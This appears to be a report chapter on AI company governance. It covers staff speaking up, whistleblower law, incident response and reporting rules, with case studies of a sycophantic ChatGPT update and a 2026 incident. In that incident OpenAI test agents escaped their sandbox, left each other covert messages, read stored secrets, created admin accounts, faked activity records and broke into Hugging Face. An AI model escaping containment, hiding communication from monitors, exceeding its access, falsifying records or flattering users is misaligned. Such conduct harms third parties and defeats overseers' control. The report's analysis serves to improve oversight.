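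Managers seem to influence whether staff speak up. Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they saw their manager as open to ideas, largely because they felt safer doing so. The link was strongest among the best performers. Because the study was a survey, the link could also arise because managers become more open when their staff bring them useful ideas. Restaurant workers also rarely have to decide whether to challenge a billion-dollar launch, so the findings may not apply to staff overseeing AI systems.

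Fear is only part of why employees don't report wrongdoing. In 2010, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, asked them what would matter in deciding whether to report it. They cared more about whether the report would lead to action than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. Still, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisal.

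Survey respondents may overstate their willingness to speak up. But if the finding holds at AI companies, ignoring warnings could silence as many people as punishing the people who raise them. A company that wants to hear about problems has to answer each report with a decision and a reason, even when it decides not to act.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

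OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack, or disclose what the three had done.

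The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information to a news site that had written about models that are harder to monitor. Their accounts of the disputed conduct differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter describes an investigation without precedent, during which the company was still developing its policies, and maintains that he tried to follow them as they stood.
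- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter states that board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

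Nobody outside the company can tell which side is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold details, including the former employees' privacy and a possible lawsuit, but without those details outsiders can't check its claim of a pattern. The three have an interest in presenting their conduct well. Both accounts may be partly true, since a policy can be clear about ordinary work but give little guidance on an investigation that nobody had planned for.

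OpenAI's board could settle the dispute by giving a neutral lawyer the policies in force that summer, the messages to METR and any approvals from managers. The lawyer could then report whether each person broke a rule that existed at the time, without publishing the material.

Korbak and colleagues also say the dismissals have a *chilling effect*, meaning they discourage people who did nothing wrong from speaking. They write that if normal conduct can suddenly be grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". In Reason's terms, a just culture needs everyone to know where that line is. Staff could be left guessing even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because colleagues who don't know the grounds can't tell which behaviour to avoid.

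The evidence for the chilling effect is thin so far, since it comes mainly from the people who lost their jobs. Many OpenAI employees had also been willing to disagree in public, and 394 of them signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, according to the letter. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, so the petition is weak evidence of whether someone would now send an e-mail like the one about monitoring. At the end of October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

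### Confidentiality and outside evaluators

Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they point to a real conflict between an AI company's need to keep secrets and outside evaluators' need to learn some of them.

Critics of AI companies sometimes underrate the case for secrecy. A description of how a model escaped its test environment may help an attacker if engineers haven't yet fixed the weakness. Insiders can be a threat too. AsiaOne reports that prosecutors have accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room and that, according to a court filing, he used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Until recently, anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. A company correcting such lax practices will naturally become stricter about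 who can share information and what they can share.

An evaluator who sees only approved documents can't find what the company has overlooked. An investigator often has to ask a question, get a quick answer and follow it up, which is impossible if each message needs a week of legal review. Agreements between companies are even harder, because if several developers promise not to build models that they can't monitor, each has to reveal something about how its models work, and this is among the most valuable information a developer has.

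In such a situation, an individual employee may end up deciding what to share, which is bad for everyone. The employee risks her job with each message, the company can't easily check what information has been shared outside it, and the evaluator doesn't know what the employee has held back.

OpenAI and other developers could reduce the conflict with rules that they write before an investigation starts:

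- a list of what staff may share freely, what needs approval and what they may never share;
- a named person who must answer requests for approval within hours;
- a log of what evaluators received;
- a promise that nobody will face discipline for sharing something with approval, even if the company later regrets it.

Korbak and colleagues similarly urge OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to honour Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Such access would let evaluators look things up themselves, under a contract with the company, without relying on one employee's judgement about what to send. It would also mean more people could leak secrets, so the company would have to vet evaluators as carefully as its own staff.

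### Whistleblower protection

If the internal route fails, an employee may consider whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Her protection depends on where she works, what her job is, what she reports and to whom.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. Since August 2026, it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. Company policies provide additional channels for raising concerns.

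| | Who has protection | What they can report | Through which channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
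| EU directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases |
| OpenAI's policy | Staff | Safety concerns and suspected violations of law or company policy | Managers or an anonymous hotline, among others |
| Anthropic's policy | Staff | Violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer or others, including a board member if the complaint concerns the officer |

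SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as the risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

The other ground, a violation of the law itself, may be more useful in practice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who reports that her company is skipping a test it promised to run could therefore have protection even if she can't show that anyone is likely to die.

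Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates on it, and inform their directors of reports at least quarterly. Anonymity offers little protection when only a few people knew about the problem, because the reporter may be easy to identify. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

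The EU directive protects more kinds of people. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. Whistleblowers may report directly to a public authority, and may go public if the authority fails to act in time or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. If a whistleblower then suffers harm at work, the employer must show that the report was not the reason. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has its own anonymous reporting tool.

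Company policies vary more. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but found that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticising an employer. It urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, three Chinese developers, to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy.

OpenAI used such agreements too. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign one when he left, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. Commentators noticed how few specific allegations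 the letter contained, which can make whistleblowers seem less credible, but Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the signatories' agreements may have kept them from saying more.

### What remains unprotected

The largest gap in protection is for people who report dangers that are legal. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. SB 53 covers only the most extreme of these risks. A chatbot that reinforced the delusions of thousands of users, one at a time, might fall outside it because no single incident would harm 50 people.

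Many people at AI companies fall outside SB 53's special protection. It leaves out contractors, and a programmer who notices a problem may not qualify if safety isn't part of her job. California's general labour law protects her only if she has reasonable cause to suspect a legal violation.

SB 53's list of recipients also excludes outside evaluators and journalists. The law does not protect an employee who gives METR information without permission, even if METR could understand it better than the attorney general's office. The list makes sense as a way to protect trade secrets, but it leaves people in Korbak's position dependent on their employer's rules.

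Staff at deployers have even less protection. If a nurse in an EU hospital reports that nobody has trained the people overseeing a high-risk AI tool, she can't yet point to a breach of the AI Act's oversight duties, because those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. She may have to rely on data protection law, medical device rules or national law.

Even people protected against retaliation may struggle to prove it. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. A company that dismisses a critic for real misconduct also can't easily prove to the public that it wasn't retaliating.

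A lawsuit also takes years, and some employees can't wait that long. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave the country. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand its current proposals for a federal law on AI whistleblowers. Such a law could protect workers nationwide, including contractors, who report serious dangers even when no existing rule has been broken. To help visa holders, it would also need a fast way to suspend a dismissal while a court or agency examines it.

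## Responding when a system goes wrong

*Incident response* is the organised work of noticing that a system has gone wrong, limiting the harm, telling the people affected and deciding when to start again. Computer security teams have done this for decades, and AI companies have borrowed many of their methods. OpenAI's detailed public accounts of two incidents, the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, show where a response can fail when the problem is an AI system's own behaviour.

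### The steps of a response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes incident response guidance that many security teams follow. The 2012 version described a cycle in which a separate team prepared for incidents, usually dealt with each one in a day or two, and reviewed it afterwards. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that cycle in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* because incidents had become frequent and recovery often took weeks or months. They want incident response to be part of an organisation's ordinary work, and they advise teams to share many lessons as soon as they learn them, before recovery is finished.

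For an AI system, the steps need roughly these people:

| Step | Who acts | What they must know | Authority they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Safety, security and product managers | How the system fails, and what depends on it | To set stop rules and pay for drills |
| Detection | Testers, users, front-line staff, operators of automated monitors | What normal behaviour looks like | To open a case without proof |
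| Triage | On-call responder | How bad it could get, and what colleagues have already seen | To call in specialists and order a temporary stop |
| Containment | Engineers, or the clinical lead in a hospital | What a shutdown would break | To halt, restrict or replace the system |
| Notification | Security, legal and communications staff | Who may be affected, and what the law requires | To share facts before the investigation ends |
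| Recovery | An executive with no deadline at stake | Whether the fix removed the cause | To refuse a restart |

Saul (2026), who manages an Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to prepare by documenting how each AI system degrades. He also advises drawing a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. A hospital that uses the head CT tool could decide in advance that the radiologist on duty may switch it off at night, and that staff will then sort the queue by hand.

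*Triage* means deciding how serious a problem is and who should deal with it. If pausing a system costs C and would prevent a serious incident costing H, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of that incident is greater than C/H. If a day's pause costs $50,000 and an incident would cost $20 million, that threshold is 0.25%. A responder could be right to pause even if 399 of every 400 pauses were unnecessary. Most of those pauses will look like mistakes to the researchers whose work she stops, so she needs managers who will defend her.

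Companies often notify others too late because their lawyers want confirmed facts, while another company may need a warning early enough to change its passwords. The legal duties to notify are patchy. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI informed EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force has since said developers must disclose incidents immediately.

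### Where computer security practice fits AI

Much of the security routine also applies to AI systems. AI developers need to limit what a system can access, preserve evidence, score the severity of problems and rehearse their response. But the routine depends on a definition of an incident that leaves out many AI failures.

Nelson and colleagues use the US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or breaks the law or security rules. SecurityWeek reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adopted a similar definition in 2024 for its first exercise on AI incidents. The flattering version of ChatGPT hardly met that definition, because nobody had broken in and the service was running normally.

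The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA filled part of this gap in October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary recommendations. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system causes a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not.

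The two definitions overlap, and some failures fit neither:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker tricks an AI agent into leaking data | Yes | No, because the attacker instructed it |
| An AI agent makes an unauthorised payment on its own | Not necessarily | Yes |
| AI agents break into another company during a test | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot starts flattering its users after an update | No | Probably not |

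In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incident management with more than 400 participants. Its report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), includes harm from misuse and malfunction in its scope. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the agency now uses for AI.) NIST plans to update its incident response guidance and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A hospital that spots a fault in a vendor's model, for example, would benefit from having those responsibilities settled beforehand.

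Even with a better definition, it is hard to say how much bad behaviour amounts to an incident. A chatbot can be slightly too agreeable, whereas a server either has an unauthorised administrator or doesn't. Rare harms can also be hard to notice in a trial but numerous after release. Suppose an update raises the share of conversations in which a chatbot encourages a delusion from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000. A trial of 20,000 conversations would contain about six such conversations instead of two, which a reviewer could easily put down to chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, the same update would cause 100,000 extra cases every week.

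Containment is different too, because people depend on the model. An IT department can isolate an infected laptop and lend its owner another, but switching off a model may leave a hospital without its triage queue or a business without its customer service. Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many objected that the company restored access for paying subscribers within days. A developer that keeps the previous version ready to run can act much sooner than one whose only option is to shut the service down.

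Recovery from an ordinary computer attack often involves wiping the affected machines and restoring them from clean copies. However, rebuilding the server will not remove bad behaviour that a model learned during training.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and then withdrew an update that made its model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger or encouraging impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

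| Date (2025) | What happened | What failed or worked |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Automated tests and a small user trial look good, but some expert testers feel the model is slightly off | Knowledge failed: no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Before launch | OpenAI decides to release the update | Stop rules failed: problems of personality did not formally block a launch |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update without announcing it | Nobody had told users what to look out for |
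| 26–27 April | Staff monitor feedback and conclude by Sunday that something is wrong | Detection worked, but only after release |
| Late on 27 April | Staff change the model's standing instructions | Containment worked in part, within hours |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours | Containment worked |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account and new launch rules | Lessons came quickly |

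The people who decided to launch knew about the testers' unease and had the power to delay, so routing and authority were not the main problems. They had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague feeling, and they had no rule for how much weight to give the feeling.

OpenAI trusted its trial results more than it should have, because it had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then tested it in a trial that also relied on ratings and preferences. A model that has learned to please people will do well in such a trial, so the result was not independent evidence that the update was good. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but had not yet made this work part of the launch process.

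The testers' warning looks right in hindsight, but it was hard to act on at the time. They were mostly worried about a change in tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year, and it did not report in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. That frequency matters because a company that cancelled every release on a hunch would release very little.

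OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week without cancelling it. That would have given the testers time to collect examples of what bothered them, and someone time to write a test for it. The delay would have done little harm, since the company expected the update to be fairly subtle.

The response after release was good by comparison. OpenAI could act quickly because it had an earlier version to restore and the fault was easy to see. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of the chatbot supporting delusions and destructive ideas. A subtler fault that users enjoyed might have lasted for months. OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people the update harmed in the days it was live.

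Willison (2025) found the company's first statement short on detail but compared the later one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. A post-mortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes made in response.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good. The company also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

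The new rules would have given the testers a stronger position in April 2025. But they do not specify how many uneasy testers are enough to stop a launch, so an executive still has to decide, probably with a release date approaching. A firmer rule could require someone outside the team that built the update to answer each tester's concern in writing before launch.

### The Hugging Face incident of 2026

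The Hugging Face attack involved more people and gave OpenAI more chances to stop it. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. It had turned off some safeguards so the tests would show the models' full ability.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What failed or worked |
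|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents leaving each other messages on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission | Routing failed: leaders handling the July outage did not know |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Stop rules failed |
| 5 July | After the server goes down, responders find that an intruder has administrator control. They take it offline | Containment worked, but routing failed |
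| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Stop rules failed: nobody had shown that the agents could not get out again |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Detection failed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Detection failed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data | Knowledge failed: OpenAI did not know its models were involved |
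| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders start stopping the tests at 17:37 | Detection worked late, and containment was slow |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the link and informs Hugging Face | Notification worked |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Notification worked |

The team in late May had seen the two behaviours that mattered most, unauthorised communication between agents and unauthorised internet access. The responders of 27 June had worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Yet on 5 July the company's leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Nelson and colleagues hope to prevent this kind of loss of information by having teams share lessons immediately.

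The advice of 27 June made more sense at the time than it does in hindsight. The agents were taking a hacking test, so a responder would expect them to probe computers, and stopping the run would have spoiled the results. But the agents were using OpenAI's own infrastructure in a way the test did not allow for. A written rule to stop any run that leaves its permitted area would have required stopping this one, even if nobody foresaw an attack on another company. The technical report's use of the word "advised" also leaves it unclear whether the on-call staff were making the decision or helping someone else make it.

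The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, even without hindsight. By then responders knew that someone had taken control of a server that the tests relied on. OpenAI had reasons to think it had solved the problem, because it had rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found, removed a password that many research jobs shared, and informed the software's developer. But other weaknesses could have remained, and the agents had just shown that they were good at finding them. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

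Rebuilding the server also didn't change what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained some of the agents while the message board existed, and on 8 July they found a new way to leave each other messages. An executive deciding on the restart would have needed advice from someone who understood the models' training, as well as from a security engineer, to know this could happen.

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained deeper control of OpenAI's systems. Staff may have been delayed more by not knowing what to stop than by lacking the authority to stop it. The alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts, and staff only later connected it to the hacking test.

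Once OpenAI suspected its own models, it acted quickly. Its responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the passwords. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, and sharing evidence made the link much clearer. A call on 17 July with the right question might have saved three days. A call about the odd activity in late June or early July could not have revealed the link, because the attack had not happened yet.

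OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Those signals are easier to pick out in hindsight, because agents did many other strange things that spring, most of which presumably led nowhere. But the company had a warning in May, another in June and a compromised server in July, and nobody had the job of putting these together.

### What OpenAI changed

In the technical report, OpenAI promises to centralise incident response in a new protocol for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The list will include attempts to get around limits and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause a system, isolate it, notify outsiders or approve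 a restart.

These plans match the failures quite well. Such a list would have required staff to escalate the observations of late May and 27 June, whatever those on duty thought of them. Naming who approves a restart would have made one person answerable for 7 July. The plans still depend on what the list counts as severe. Staff will start to ignore it if every odd message between agents qualifies, and the next warning may fall below the threshold if few do.

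OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring and introduced the 30-minute targets for issuing alerts and for pausing activity that staff cannot clear. The people who receive the most severe alerts can end the experiment themselves, and the company is working on a way to end it automatically if they do not answer. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but this would have helped only if they had then stopped the tests. An alert to staff on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, did not prevent it.

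In November, OpenAI announced a central stop system called Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as able to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitor or a person marks a job for stopping, and Control Room records this.
2. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
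3. If the job is on the stop list, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them, and OpenAI wants to reduce it further. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This design, which engineers call "fail-closed", is right for a safety system, but a fault in Control Room will stop a lot of legitimate research, and researchers may then ask for a way around it. The system covers all research on frontier models, while OpenAI handles its public products separately.

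The halt was probably never the slowest step. OpenAI's targets allow about an hour to issue an alert and decide what to do, so a halt that takes 35 seconds adds only about 1%. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because nobody decided to use one. It could have helped a good deal on 19 July, once responders knew which tests to stop.

Stopping a model's output does not undo what it has already done. On 20 July OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. An agent could also leave a program running that needs no further output from the model, so responders need to be able to cut off its network access and revoke its passwords too.

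OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages of a model's development and use. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment after public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that the job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway.

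The automatic stop is the most important of these changes for an incident like this one, because it would act on the key fact without waiting for anyone to interpret it. Safeguards for public release would not have stopped the model that did most of the damage, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Drills that would test the changes

OpenAI designed these reforms around an incident it now understands. To learn whether they would work in the next one, it has to test them on problems its staff don't expect. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

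The most common drill is a *tabletop exercise*, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI failure. CISA used its second AI exercise to test a draft plan for sharing information with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

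Such exercises are cheap, and they can reveal that two people each think the other has authority to shut a system down. But everyone in the room knows that there is an emergency. At OpenAI, the difficulty from May to July was that people in different teams saw different parts of the problem and did not recognise it as one. A developer in that position would learn more from unannounced tests of each step:

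| What the drill tests | How to run it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Plant harmless signs of misbehaviour where a research team will find them | Time until someone with power to pause hears about it |
| Judgement | Give on-call staff old case files, including some like that of 27 June, mixed with harmless ones | Share of dangerous runs stopped, and share of harmless ones |
| Halting | Order a stop at 3 a.m. on a decoy job that has started other programs | Time to halt, and anything still running afterwards |
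| Restarting | Leave a known weakness in a rebuilt test system | Whether the person approving the restart finds it |
| Launch review | Add a flawed model to the candidates for release, with a safeguard against actually releasing it | Whether reviewers block it, and on what evidence |

The routing drill matters most for OpenAI, because routing failed in both May and July and stopping a system faster does not fix that. The launch drill would test whether an executive follows the rules introduced after the sycophantic update even when that is difficult, such as by blocking a model with excellent user ratings because two testers dislike its tone.

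The company should set the pass marks before each drill and count false alarms as well as misses. It would also need many drills, because even if responders passed 20 in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty quick tests of the stop system are easy to arrange, but 20 realistic drills involving several teams could take years.

If drills are frequent, responders may start to assume that a real alert is another exercise. They can guard against this by carrying out the full response to every alert. Some drills will then stop a real training run, and the company has to accept that loss in advance.

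## Reporting and investigating incidents

Drills cover failures that somebody has already imagined. To prepare for other failures, an organisation has to find out why things went wrong in its own work and at other companies, then check that its fixes work.

### Near misses and post-mortems

Near misses let companies learn without anyone being hurt, and they usually outnumber harmful incidents. Suppose one in every 50 escapes from a test environment does harm. On average, 49 harmless escapes will come before the first harmful one, and a company that records only harm will learn nothing from them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an outside evaluator, had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which major developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log all such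 events and investigate the worst in depth.

John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the *blameless* post-mortem in 2012, in which the writers assume that people did what made sense to them with the information they had. A blameless account of the alert on 27 June would explain why OpenAI's on-call staff thought the hacking test could safely continue, and what information would have led them to stop it. Only telling staff to be more careful would leave the next person on call no better prepared.

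A blameless investigation can still hold people accountable by requiring them to explain their decisions and put right what followed, without punishing them. Discipline for reckless acts, which Reason's concept of just culture allows for, should be handled in a separate process.

The case for protecting people from blame is weaker for executives than for engineers. An engineer who admits a mistake often tells the company something it could not have learned otherwise, whereas an executive's rejection of a written warning is already documented in e-mail. A post-mortem should therefore cover decisions about deadlines and budgets in as much detail as the decisions of whoever was on call.

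### Root causes and fixes

*Root-cause analysis* means working backwards from an incident and asking what made each step possible. The name is a little misleading, because serious incidents rarely have only one root cause. In the Hugging Face attack, one line of questions leads to the server that agents used as a message board, and another leads to the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

A third line of questions concerns the test itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the permitted method. Each line of questions suggests a different fix, so a review that stopped at the first answer would have missed the other two.

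Many reviews end in weak fixes. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 root-cause analyses at an American academic hospital and found that the most common remedy was more training and that similar events kept happening. The US Department of Veterans Affairs ranks equipment changes that make an error impossible as stronger remedies than new policies or training. By that standard, OpenAI's automatic stop for any training job that reaches the internet is a stronger fix than its list of behaviours that staff must escalate.

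Each fix also needs an owner, a deadline and a test by someone who didn't build it, because fixes can be incomplete. OpenAI stopped training and running the research models on 25 July but found a saved version still running on 29 July, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

### What developers must report

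Four sets of rules matter most for reporting incidents to governments. As of early December 2026, they stand as follows:

| Rule | In force? | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
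| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | The same definition as in SB 53 | 72 hours after learning of the incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, cut to 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach | The national market surveillance authority |
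| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Yes, but signing is voluntary | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The code details how developers can meet a binding duty. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they have signed the code. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Under the code, reports should also include a root-cause analysis and any relevant data on near misses, so the code is the most useful of the four for learning from incidents.

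New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CIO Dive reported the 72-hour deadline from the state's announcement. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face attack

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces SB 53's list of four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

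Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the attack may have met some parts of the fourth definition but arguably not all. The test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to provoke deception. But in July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI, and it is hard to show that one attack with limited damage made a catastrophe more likely.

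On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 26 August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity records in at least 96 of the transcripts they examined, about 7%. Even this finding might not settle the legal question, because the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer rather than people.

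A developer should not need to investigate for a month to know whether it must report an incident. Arnold and Llerena would require a brief notice for a much wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that hurt nobody, and would let officials demand details later. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. California would not have learned from a report with those four items that OpenAI had seen warning signs since May.

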